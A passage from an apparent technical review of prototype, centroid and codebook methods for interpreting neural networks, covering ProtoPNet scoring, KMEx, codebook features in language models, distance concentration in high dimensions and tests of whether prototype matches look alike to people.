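Small distances affect the score most, unlike in the earlier network. If *ε* is 0.0001, the score is 9.21 at a squared distance of 0, 4.61 at 0.01, 0.69 at 1 and 0.10 at 10. In one example, a woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a prototype of a head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype of a wing. With the same *ε*, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.0124. Both patches are very close to their prototypes, but the head's score is about one and a half times the wing's.

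To see how the scores combine, suppose there are only two classes, puffin and gull, with two prototypes each, and a photograph has three patches. The patches' squared distances from the puffin-bill prototype are 0.01, 0.8 and 3, which give scores of 4.61, 0.81 and 0.29. Only the highest score, 4.61, counts. The table gives the best match for each of the four prototypes.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Score |
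|---|---|---|
| Puffin bill | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Puffin wing | 1 | 0.69 |
| Gull bill | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Gull wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The two class scores are

puffin: 4.61 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 3.04) = 2.58

gull: 2.40 + 3.04 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 0.69) = 2.79

The prediction is gull, with a probability of about 55%, although the closest match in the photograph is to a puffin's bill. A rule that picked the nearest prototype would have predicted puffin. "This looks like a puffin's bill" would be accurate but would explain the prediction poorly, because the prediction depends on all four scores. Explaining why the full network predicted one species rather than another takes at least 20 scores.

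### Training the prototypes and tying them to real patches

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, which they can repeat. In the first, they fix the last layer's weights at 1 and −0.5 and train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. This stage reduces the classification error, a cluster cost and a separation cost. For each image, the cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own class. The separation cost is minus the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of another class, so reducing it moves the patches away from those prototypes.

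The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest patch activation from a training image of its own class. Each prototype is then the activation of a real image patch, which a researcher can display. Unlike a centroid, which averages many activations, a projected prototype is a single example and may not lie in the middle of a group.

The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty drives the negative weights towards zero, so the network depends less on reasoning such as "this is a gull because nothing in it looks like a puffin".

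Projection could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it will not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little, the right class has a large enough lead, and the weights between different classes are zero. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of more than 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. That is more than three matches as strong as the woodpecker's wing would contribute, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

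To display a prototype, the method enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The rectangle has no effect on the prediction, which uses the similarity score, and a viewer may find something in the rectangle that had little to do with that score.

The patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually matched background, and Chen and colleagues could remove them automatically.

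"This Looks Like That" compares six standard image networks with ProtoPNet versions built on them. Accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points in the two VGG versions and fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points in the other four. ResNet-152 had the largest loss, from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a complete explanation then has three times as many prototypes. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7%.

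### Replacing a point with a ball

A single patch is an ambiguous example of a concept. If the prototype is a patch of blue feathers on a rounded head, the match could depend on the colour, the shape or the texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces each prototype with a ball that can contain many training patches, so a viewer can look for what those patches have in common.

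The ball has a centre *c* and a size *r*, both of which training adjusts. If *d* is now the distance from a patch to *c*, the similarity score is the smaller of two values:

log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)) and log((*r* + 1)/(*r* + *ε*))

The second value is a ceiling, so all patches with *d*² below *r* have the same score. Ma and colleagues call *r* the radius, although in this formula it limits the squared distance. With *r* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.0001, patches at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.04 both score 3.04. The score therefore doesn't distinguish more typical patches in the ball from less typical ones.

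The training patches in a ball serve as its pictures, so projection is unnecessary. To get enough patches into the balls, Ma and colleagues changed the cluster cost so that it pulls several prototypes of the correct class (ten for ProtoPNet) towards each training image, not just the nearest one. A second cost keeps the balls small. After training, they remove any ball that contains no training patches.

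The starting size of the balls affects how many are usable after training. In one network with 202 prototypes, a starting value of 4 left 61 usable balls, and removing the rest lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. A value of 4.5 left about 188, and removing the rest did not lower accuracy. With a value of 5, all 202 were usable. Larger balls are easier to fill with patches, but those patches can have less in common.

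Balls and points were about equally accurate. On ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 network, balls scored 77.9% and points 78.0%. With DenseNet-161 the scores were 80.7% and 80.1%, both below the original network's 82.2%.

Readers can use the extra pictures to correct a plausible first guess about what a prototype represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's prototype appeared to show a red throat, which is the feature a birdwatcher would name. The ball that matched a similar photograph contained both red and grey throats, so its network seemed to be matching the grey head and its border with the white breast. The two prototypes came from separately trained networks, though, so ProtoPNet's may have depended on the red. In a small user study, people correctly guessed which of two species the network had predicted in 62.1% of cases when shown balls and 51.5% when shown points.

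### Installing centroids in a trained network

ProtoPNet requires training a new network. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. Its method, KMEx (K-means explainer), averages the patch activations of each training image into one vector and runs k-means separately on the vectors of each class. KMEx assigns a new image the class of the nearest centroid, so each class's region is a union of Voronoi cells, one for each of its centroids.

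The centroids are whole-image prototypes, so they can show that an image resembles certain other images, but not which part of it is similar. Gautam and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate which pixels contributed to the resemblance. They represent each centroid by showing the training images nearest to it.

On seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original ResNet34's. It used 20 centroids per class for the celebrity-face dataset and five per class for the others. Such a small difference is plausible because the original network has already learned to separate the classes, so k-means only has to find where each class lies.

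KMEx explains its own predictions, not those of the original network. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In later tests on the bird photographs, the original network was 79.1% accurate and KMEx was 78.6% accurate. With those accuracies, the two could disagree on anywhere from about 0.5% to 42% of the photographs. Anyone using KMEx to explain the original network therefore also needs to know how often the two agree.

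Gautam and colleagues also looked for "ghosted" prototypes, which are not the nearest prototype to any training image. In a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole images, between 16% and 70% of the prototypes were ghosted, depending on the dataset. KMEx had none, as expected when k-means places a few centres among thousands of images. ProtoPNet's predictions are based on a sum that includes every prototype's score, so the finding does not support Gautam and colleagues' claim that ghosted prototypes cannot be reached from the predictions. It does show that many of ProtoPNet's prototypes represent the training data poorly.

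A test on the celebrity photographs, which have labels for 40 attributes, supports this. When ProtoPNet had 12 or more prototypes, the images nearest to them covered at most 32 attributes, while KMEx's coverage kept growing with the number of centroids.

### Prototypes in ordinary networks

A March 2026 paper argues that many standard image classifiers are already prototype models. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, consider networks that average their patch activations and then apply a linear layer, as ResNet and DenseNet do. If *hᵣ* is the activation of patch *r*, *R* is the number of patches and *cⱼ* is the weight vector for class *j*, the class score without its constant is

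((1/*R*) Σᵣ *hᵣ*) · *cⱼ* = (1/*R*) Σᵣ (*hᵣ* · *cⱼ*)

For example, with patches (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the class vector (3, 1), the patch scores are 3 and 2, which average 2.5. Averaging the patches first gives (0.5, 1), which also scores 2.5. The network can therefore be read as comparing every patch with one prototype per class and averaging the results.

The equation holds for any weights, including random ones, so it doesn't show that a network has learned useful prototypes. "Prototype" is also a loose term here, because an activation can have a high dot product with a class vector without being near it, as in the output layer of a language model.

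The class vectors separate the classes well, but Boubekki and Clemmensen found that they were poor examples of their classes. In a ResNet34, the average cosine similarity between a class vector and the images of that class was about 0.5 on each of three datasets. For KMEx with one centroid per class, it was between 0.79 and 0.93.

The paper also tests a classifier that assigns each patch to the nearest centroid and predicts the class whose centroids receive the most patches. One version uses activations from the last of the network's four blocks, and another combines activations from the last three to get a finer map of the image. The table shows accuracy on test photographs from STL-10, which has ten classes, and from the 200 bird species.

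| Classifier | STL-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Patch votes, last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Patch votes, last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.7% | 66.4% |

With the last block, using patch votes lowers the score by 0.6 points on STL-10 and 3.9 on the birds, a modest loss for a rule that ignores how close each patch is to its centroid. Adding earlier blocks gives more detailed maps but loses 26 points on the birds, probably because earlier activations carry more information about colour and texture than about species.

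ProtoPNet did much worse here than in 2018. It was 12.7 points behind the original network on the birds, compared with 3.1 points when Chen and colleagues used the same design on cropped photographs. It classified 99.4% of the training photographs correctly, so it overfitted. The accuracy lost by using trained prototypes evidently depends a great deal on how they are trained. These recent measurements used ResNet34, which dates from 2015, and the loss could be different in larger and newer vision models.

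### Codebooks inside a language model

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds centres to a trained transformer language model by inserting codebooks after its attention heads, after its feedforward blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately), or after both. Each codebook replaces an activation with the sum of the *k* codes with the highest cosine similarity to it.

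Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the codes are (2, 0), (0, 1.5) and (−1, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.89, 0.45 and −0.32. With *k* = 1, the rest of the network receives (2, 0), and with *k* = 2 it receives the sum of the first two codes, (2, 1.5). Choosing several codes lets the network combine properties, such as a word's topic and its grammatical role, without a separate code for every combination.

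The output of a head or block must pass through its codebook before being added to the model's main stream of activations. The main stream has no codebook, so information from earlier layers can still bypass the codebooks.

Training continues with the usual next-word loss and a second loss that keeps the chosen codes close to the activation they replace. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the choice of codes, as in other forms of vector quantisation. Tamkin and colleagues also tried learning codes for an unchanged language model, but this approach performed much worse. Their codes therefore explain a modified network, whereas VQLC's explain an unmodified one.

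### A task with known states

Language has no agreed list of the concepts a model should represent, so Tamkin and colleagues first used an artificial task. In this task, a system has 100 states, each numbered with two digits, with ten permitted moves from each state. The network sees sequences of digits, such as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9 for the states 18, 00 and 39, and has to predict the next digit. To do this well, it must keep track of the current state and learn the permitted moves.

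The analysis focused on a network with codebooks after both attention heads and feedforward blocks, and with *k* = 1. Many of its codes responded to a single state. When used to identify states, these codes were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons, set to find the same share of cases. Other codes responded to a particular digit after a particular state. Each layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each of the 686 such combinations to have its own.

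Tamkin and colleagues then ran the network on one state, replaced its feedforward codes with those for another state, and recomputed the output. Across 500 random pairs of states, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one feedforward layer, or only in the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the removal tests used for VQLC, because the researchers predicted which output would appear, not just that it would change.

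However, only 63.65% of the moves this network generated were permitted, compared with 96.77% for the original network without codebooks. Networks that used more codes at a time recovered most of the loss, reaching 91.53% with 16 codes and 95.82% with 128, although they also had larger codebooks. Someone explaining one of those networks would have to interpret 16 or 128 codes in each codebook for every token. A network with *k* = 1 and codebooks only after the attention heads scored 96.39%, but it had no codes to explain its feedforward blocks.

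### Controlling what a language model writes about

The same trade-off appeared in ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes at a time, and trained it on Wikipedia articles. It predicted the next token correctly 46.68% of the time, compared with 50.52% for the same model without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 46.75%, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. With 64 codes at a time, accuracy rose to 48.44%.

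A smaller model trained on children's stories lost less. Its accuracy was 57.91% with eight attention codes and 59.27% without codebooks.

Some codes responded to months of the year, names beginning with B, or topics such as football. But a code's concept is not always clear from the words that activate it. One code was active in passages about fighting, yet it could respond to "the" and not to "quarrel" beside it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. In such cases, a researcher who listed a centre's nearest tokens without reading the surrounding text would give the centre a misleading name.

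To control the topic, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage, picked those that seemed to match a topic, and switched them on for every token the model generated. In the Wikipedia model, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95% when they replaced all the active codes in the selected heads, and to 47.5% when they replaced one code per head. For films, the share rose from 27.5% to 90% with all codes and to 42.5% with one per head.

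Switching on 8 to 16 codes had a large effect on the topics of the children's stories. The dragon codes raised the share of stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%, and the fire codes raised the share that mentioned fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appeared only when it suited the plot, even though its codes were active from the first word. A simple word search counted the mentions, so these percentages don't measure how well the topic fitted. They are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on about 40 stories.

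## Overlapping concepts, high dimensions and the number of centres

Tamkin and colleagues let their network use several codes at a time because an activation usually has several properties. A method that assigns each activation to one centre needs a different centre for every combination of properties, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as the number of properties increases.

### One centre for every combination

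Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "striped", "wet" and "facing left", vary independently across image patches. Ten directions are enough to describe them, because the activation is the sum of the vectors for the attributes present, and ten scores recover which ones those are. If each activation is instead assigned to a single centre, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations needs its own centre. Striped patches would be spread across 512 centres, and nothing in the list links those centres, so someone would have to notice what they have in common. Twenty attributes would need 1,048,576 centres, more than the 980,000 patch activations in the bird example.

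A space can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives a limit of exp(*ε*²*d*/*C*) such directions, where *d* is the number of dimensions, *ε* is the accepted deviation and *C* is a constant. However, these directions interfere with each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. If ten other concepts of equal strength are present, they typically shift a concept's score by about 5% of its own contribution, and 1,000 others shift it by 49%. Directions can therefore represent a huge number of concepts only if few of them occur together.

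The argument against centres is weaker when attributes are related, because combinations that never occur need no centre. Few animals, for example, have both a beak and fur. The problem also comes from assigning each activation to only one centre. If several assignments are allowed, a yes-or-no attribute needs only two centres, one for activations that have it and one for those that don't. Ten such pairs, or 20 centres, could describe all 1,024 combinations of ten attributes, if a method could find the right pairs.

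### Several codes at once

Using several codebooks implements this idea. Four codebooks with 16 entries each contain 64 vectors in total, and choosing one entry from each codebook gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible combinations. But the entries may not match the attributes.

For example, suppose red adds (1, 1) to an activation, blue adds (−1, −1), round adds (1, −1) and square adds (−1, 1). The four activations are then (2, 0) for red and round, (0, 2) for red and square, (0, −2) for blue and round, and (−2, 0) for blue and square. One codebook for each coordinate, with the entries −2, 0 and 2, reproduces all four exactly, but the entry 0 in the first codebook means "either red and square or blue and round". One codebook for colour and another for shape would be just as accurate and much easier to understand, so reconstruction error cannot show which pair of codebooks a method has found.

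In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in an agent called IRIS. IRIS learns to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, by predicting what will happen next. It represents each picture of the game as a combination of codes from a codebook of 512, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those codes.

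The researchers let the trained agent play 714 episodes. For each code in each picture, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that matter most to a chosen part of a network. They cut out these regions and passed them to a ResNet50 trained on photographs. A code counted as consistent if its cut-outs produced similar activations in the ResNet50. For most codes, the cut-outs were barely more alike than randomly chosen ones. A handful of codes picked out grass, stone, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but even the best of these had exceptions.

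Combinations of codes did not help much. The cut-outs were very consistent when two particular codes appeared together, but each of the two pairs examined occurred in only about 0.1% of pictures. One pair appeared only in a single episode, where successive pictures look much the same anyway.

Eaton and colleagues suggest that the training causes this. The agent only has to rebuild the whole picture from all its codes together, and each code can draw on the whole picture, so nothing encourages the agent to keep one object to one code. They also say that two codes could stand for the same thing, although they did not test this separately.

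The measurement has weaknesses. About 90% of the heatmaps were blank, so the results cover only the remaining tenth. A network trained on photographs may also be unreliable for measuring whether two small pieces of a video game show the same thing. The study is still good evidence that a codebook does not automatically produce clear concepts. Tamkin and colleagues' codes for single states were much cleaner, but their artificial task had a known list of states to find.

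### Offsets, sums and the record of directions

The offsets in a mixture of factor analysers solve the counting problem differently, because one region with ten loadings can cover all 1,024 combinations. However, the data determine only the subspace that the loadings span, so the individual loadings need not match the ten attributes.

Sums of regions, as in the Minkowski hypothesis, would need ten groups of two archetypes each. This design keeps the attributes separate, but a method must first discover the groups. The test on DINOv2 used a single group and did not include this step.

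In theory, directions combine concepts better than centres do, but SAEs don't always combine them neatly either. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether adding a property to a description adds active units without switching any off. For example, the units for "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. On artificial activations built from known directions, SAEs with enough units behaved this way. The researchers then put up to five adjectives before a noun in 200 sequences and recorded which units were active on the noun. The changes in active units did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed.

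Some of the lost units may reflect real changes in the language model, since a yellow shovel might be more likely to be a toy. The test also counts a unit as lost even if its weight falls from barely above zero to zero. Part of the problem comes from the design of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of units active, so a new one must displace an old one. Bolik and colleagues also repeated Shani and colleagues' comparison with human categories, measuring similarity by the overlap between active units. This measure matched human categories no better than the original activations did, and its typicality rankings were almost unrelated to people's.

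### Why distances lose contrast

Even with the right number of centres, nearest-centre assignment needs each representation to be clearly closer to one centre than to the others. This is harder to achieve in high dimensions, where distances between random points tend to be almost equal.

Take two vectors *x* and *y* whose *d* coordinates are all independent draws from a standard bell curve. The difference between matching coordinates has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up *d* of these squares gives a squared distance with mean 2*d* and standard deviation √(8*d*). The relative spread is

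√(8*d*)/(2*d*) = √(2/*d*)

This is 100% in two dimensions, so some pairs are many times further apart than others. It is 2.2% in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's activations.

It is tempting to conclude that the nearest centre is then arbitrary, but a small difference can still be reliable. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, treat each observed point as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate. They ask how often the noise changes which of two points is closer. Suppose *x* and *y* have the same true position, *z* has a true squared distance *G* from them, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. In high dimensions, their formula makes the chance that *y* still looks closer equal to the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below

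*G*/√(12*d* + 8*G*)

In 4,096 dimensions, the closer point is the right one 67% of the time when *G* = 100, which is little better than guessing, and 96% of the time when *G* = 400. With *G* = 400, the average squared distances are 8,192 and 8,592, which differ by only 5%. As *d* increases, the closer point becomes almost certain to be the right one if *G* grows faster than √*d*, and the choice becomes random if *G* grows more slowly.

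Assigning activations to centroids is more accurate than assigning them to single examples. If *y* and *z* are exact centres with no noise of their own, only the noise in *x* along the line between them matters, and the noise in the other 4,095 dimensions cancels. With *G* = 100, the centres are 10 units apart, so an error requires noise of more than five standard deviations towards the wrong centre. If each centre is instead the average of 100 noisy activations, the assignment is still right about 99.99% of the time, compared with 67% for single examples. ProtoPNet's projected prototypes are activations of single patches, so they don't have this advantage.

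These figures are for one correct centre and one rival. With thousands of rivals, an error is more likely. The calculation also assumes independent noise, but the irrelevant part of a real activation may vary mostly in a few directions. If one of those directions runs between two centres, averaging more activations will not help.

### How many dimensions the activations use

Real activations may avoid much of the loss of contrast between distances because their coordinates are not independent. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) notes that distances concentrate more slowly when dimensions depend on one another. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions.

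For a Gaussian cloud with variance *λᵢ* along its *i*th axis, the relative spread of squared distances is still √(2/*D*), but the actual number of dimensions gives way to an effective number:

*D* = (Σᵢ *λᵢ*)²/Σᵢ *λᵢ*²

Suppose 20 axes have variance 1 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.001. Then *D* is about 29, and the spread is 26% instead of 2.2%. But if the variance of the minor axes rises to 0.01, *D* becomes about 181 and the spread falls to 10.5%, so a little variation in thousands of directions can remove much of the contrast.

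Another common measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. A sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension 2, even when crumpled in three-dimensional space. TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If *μ* is the second distance divided by the first, the average of ln *μ* should be 1/*k* on a *k*-dimensional surface. An estimate of 20 therefore means the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first.

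Mabrok applied this estimator to the six small language models in which he measured margins. Their activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, but each model's highest estimate across its layers was between 19.2 and 22.1. A second estimator gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, likewise found that the vectors for input tokens often occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, and that this redundancy grows with model size.

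Such numbers may not be true dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators give values that are too low, especially when the dimension is high. They also prove that a layer cannot increase intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as nearly all standard network components do. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers, including in Mabrok's models. In a language model, the exact dimension is zero, because finite sequences of tokens can produce only separate points. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions, which is closer to what *D* measures.

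This criticism matters less for nearest-centre methods than it might seem, because the estimates come from ratios of distances and so still describe how much the distances to near neighbours differ, whatever the true dimension. A bigger difficulty is that those neighbours may all come from the same word.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) examines this in Qwen3-8B and seven other models. Each set in the study contained 10,000 activations, each taken at a noun in a different context, and the number of different nouns varied from one to 10,000 across sets. In the early and middle layers, almost all of an activation's closest neighbours came from the same noun. In the last layers, the share of neighbours from the same noun fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance.

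The estimate of intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how many neighbours the estimator uses. In a sample of 100 nouns with 100 activations each, an estimator that uses 16 neighbours measures how one word's activations vary with context, while one that uses 512 measures how different words are arranged. The composition of the sample can also reverse a comparison. Nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when each set had 25 words with 400 occurrences per word.

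So a low estimate is not enough to show that distances separate concepts. A more direct test is to compare each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centres, and to check whether the nearest centre stays the same when the centres are learned from a different half of the data.

### Geometry that random sets share

High dimensions can also make meaningless groups look well organised. Park and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that categories form polytopes, flat-sided shapes with a concept at each corner, and tested related predictions on more than 900 WordNet concepts. For example, "mammal", "bird" and "fish" would be the corners of a triangle. In their account, the step from a broad concept such as "animal" to a narrower one such as "mammal" is also at right angles to the vector for the broad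 concept.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to sets that should not have this structure. Five made-up categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, formed the same kind of polytope. The directions for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although opposites should point in opposite directions. The patterns appeared even when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

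Any three points that are not on one line are the corners of a triangle, whatever they represent. With a few more points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, each is almost certain to be a corner, because a random point hardly ever falls inside the shape formed by the others. Random directions in that space have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.022, so it is also normal for them to be nearly at right angles. The original analysis also uses whitening, which makes the token vectors vary equally in all directions and pushes them further towards right angles.

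Golechha and colleagues studied output-layer vectors rather than clusters of activations. Concept regions still need the same kind of control, because k-means will divide even a single round cloud of points into as many clusters as the researcher specifies.

For regions drawn from labels, the control is to run the whole procedure on random groups of the same size, formed from the same activations. Ma and Wolfinger did this when they tested how well a linear classifier separated words for animals from words for plants. In Phi-2, mixing the two sets at random raised the error from 0.111 to 0.481, so the classifier did not separate random groups of these words nearly as well.

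With activations from running text, a control with random labels can still be too easy to beat. Occurrences of one word lie close together, and assigning each occurrence to a random group separates them, so the real concept would score higher just because it keeps them together. Shuffling the labels of whole words, and testing on words that were not used to draw the region, would remove this advantage. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network of the same design also shows how much of the structure comes from the inputs and the architecture alone.

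Clustering has no labels to shuffle, so a researcher can instead generate artificial activations with the same average and covariance as the real ones but no clusters, then run the same algorithm with the same number of centres. To check the naming step, the researcher can mix random batches of passages in with the real ones and see how often people find a theme in the random batches. If people confidently name 40% of the random batches, then their naming 60% of the real regions is much weaker evidence that those regions represent concepts than it would be if they rarely named random batches.

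### Choosing the number of centres

The total squared distance that k-means minimises cannot be used to choose the number of centres, because adding a centre never increases the lowest possible total. For the five activations 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9, the best total is 5.17 with two centres, 1 with three and 0 with five.

The silhouette score instead compares distances within and between clusters. For one activation, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the closest other cluster. Its score is

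(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette score is close to 1 for an activation deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 for one on a border between clusters, and negative for one that fits another cluster better. In the example, two clusters score better than three. The five activations average 0.72 when grouped as {1, 2} and {6, 7, 9}. Giving 9 its own cluster lowers the average to 0.55, because a cluster with one member scores 0 by convention and 7 is now close to a neighbouring cluster.

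In high dimensions, the silhouette score can be close to zero even when the clusters are usable. Suppose two clouds in 4,096 dimensions have variance 1 in each coordinate and centres 10 units apart. Two activations from the same cloud are typically about 90.5 units apart, and two from different clouds about 91.1. The average silhouette is only about 0.006, although assigning each activation to the nearer centre is almost always right. A low score may therefore mean that the clusters are weak, or that many irrelevant dimensions add to the distances between all activations.

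Held-out likelihood is a suitable way to choose the number of centres in a mixture. The researcher fits the mixture to part of the data and measures the probability density it assigns to the rest. Adding Gaussians raises this figure as long as they describe real structure, and lowers it once they fit noise in the training sample. But a Gaussian that describes real structure may not correspond to a new concept. Seven Gaussians might describe a ring of activations better than one, even if the ring represents a single quantity that varies smoothly. With 100 million activations, held-out likelihood might keep rising long after the Gaussians cover regions too narrow to be useful.

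Researchers also shouldn't expect the error to stop falling at a particular number of centres. Mabrok derives a bound for token vocabularies that illustrates why. If activations fill a *k*-dimensional surface, the best average squared error from replacing each one with the nearest of *N* centres falls roughly as *N* to the power −2/*k*. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many centres when *k* = 20, and about 33 million times as many when *k* = 50.

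As centres are added, broad concepts split. An "animal" region might divide into mammals and birds, then into species, and then into separate words or uses of a word. K-means gives more weight to large groups, so it doesn't always separate the most distinct concepts first. The formula from Ward's rule also gives the reduction in total squared distance when one group is split in two. Splitting 10,000 "dog" activations into equal halves whose averages are 1 unit apart lowers the total by 2,500. Separating 50 "fungus" activations from 10,000 others lowers it by only about 1,244, even if their averages are 5 units apart. The lack of a separate centre for a concept is therefore not evidence that the network fails to represent it.

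The right number of centres depends on the purpose. A few dozen may give a readable overview of a layer, but finding a rare fault takes more, as with the cats that Dreyer and colleagues found among the cartons. "Mammal" and "dog" can both be real concepts, but their regions would overlap, so no single partition can give each its own. Running the method with several numbers of centres shows which regions persist and which split, and an explanation should include the number used.

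### Whether another run finds the same centres

Two runs of k-means on the same activations can give different concepts, as with the four corners of the rectangle. Grouping the corners by short side and grouping them by long side agree on only two of the six pairs, the diagonally opposite corners, which both groupings separate. A researcher can repeat the clustering with different random seeds and count how often two activations that share a cluster in one run also share one in the next. The comparison needs a correction for chance, because with hundreds of clusters most pairs are in different clusters in every run.

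The number of centres also affects their stability. Dreyer and colleagues found that centroids changed more between parts of the data when there were more of them. To check the stability of a mixture of factor analysers, researchers should compare the subspace that each region's loadings span, not the individual loadings. SAEs need a similar check because their training also starts from random weights. Researchers match each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another, and should compare how similar these matches are with how similar matches between random directions are.

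Retraining the network is a more demanding test. The new network's coordinates have no fixed relation to the old ones, so the researcher can't meaningfully compare the positions of centres, but can compare which inputs they group together. The copies in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* arranged the same pictures differently, so a centre that reappears in every clustering of one network may be absent from another copy. Eaton and colleagues compared the uses of each code within one trained agent, so their results don't show whether a second agent would learn the same codes.

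A centre can be stable across runs without representing a concept. If activations are spread evenly along a line, every run with two centres will split the line in the middle, even though the activations do not form two groups. Activations spread evenly over a disc do not form two groups either, but the two centres can end up on opposite sides in any direction, so each run may split the disc differently.

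## Whether closeness to a centre explains the prediction

"This is a puffin because this patch looks like a puffin's bill" is a stronger claim than "this activation lies close to that prototype". The first claim is a good explanation only if people can see the resemblance, the match is enough to determine the prediction, and the network uses what the patch and the bill have in common. A built-in prototype guarantees only that the network uses its similarity score in the calculation. With a post hoc centre, the network may not use the similarity score at all.

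### Matches that people cannot see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet places close together also look alike to people. They trained three networks on the same 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used. In one test, they took a photograph in which a network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They searched for a small change to the pixels that would raise the prototype's similarity scores at the stomach and lower them at the head. No colour value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, so the altered photograph looked the same to a person. After the change, the network matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than it had originally given the head.

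All the altered photographs kept their correct class, even though the explanations no longer made sense. This can happen because ProtoPNet counts a strong match on the stomach as much as an equally strong one on the head.

This test shows that a small distance doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but because someone has to craft such noise on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary matches go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a fault that could occur by accident. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people barely notice. After training on the mixed collection, the networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species. On uncompressed versions of the same photographs, those prototypes scored much lower, and accuracy fell too.

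The networks had evidently learned to use compression marks to help identify the species, but the explanations showed only matching parts of birds. A similar problem could arise in a hospital if most images of one disease came from the same scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the risk greater with medical images than with images of birds, because people are less likely to notice when a match makes no sense.

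### What people judge to be similar

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on networks with part prototypes, describes a mismatch that occurred without any noise. The example comes from ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and sends each photograph down the branches according to its similarity to them. Parts of a bird photograph had similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, close to the maximum of 1, but may look quite unlike the prototypes to a person.

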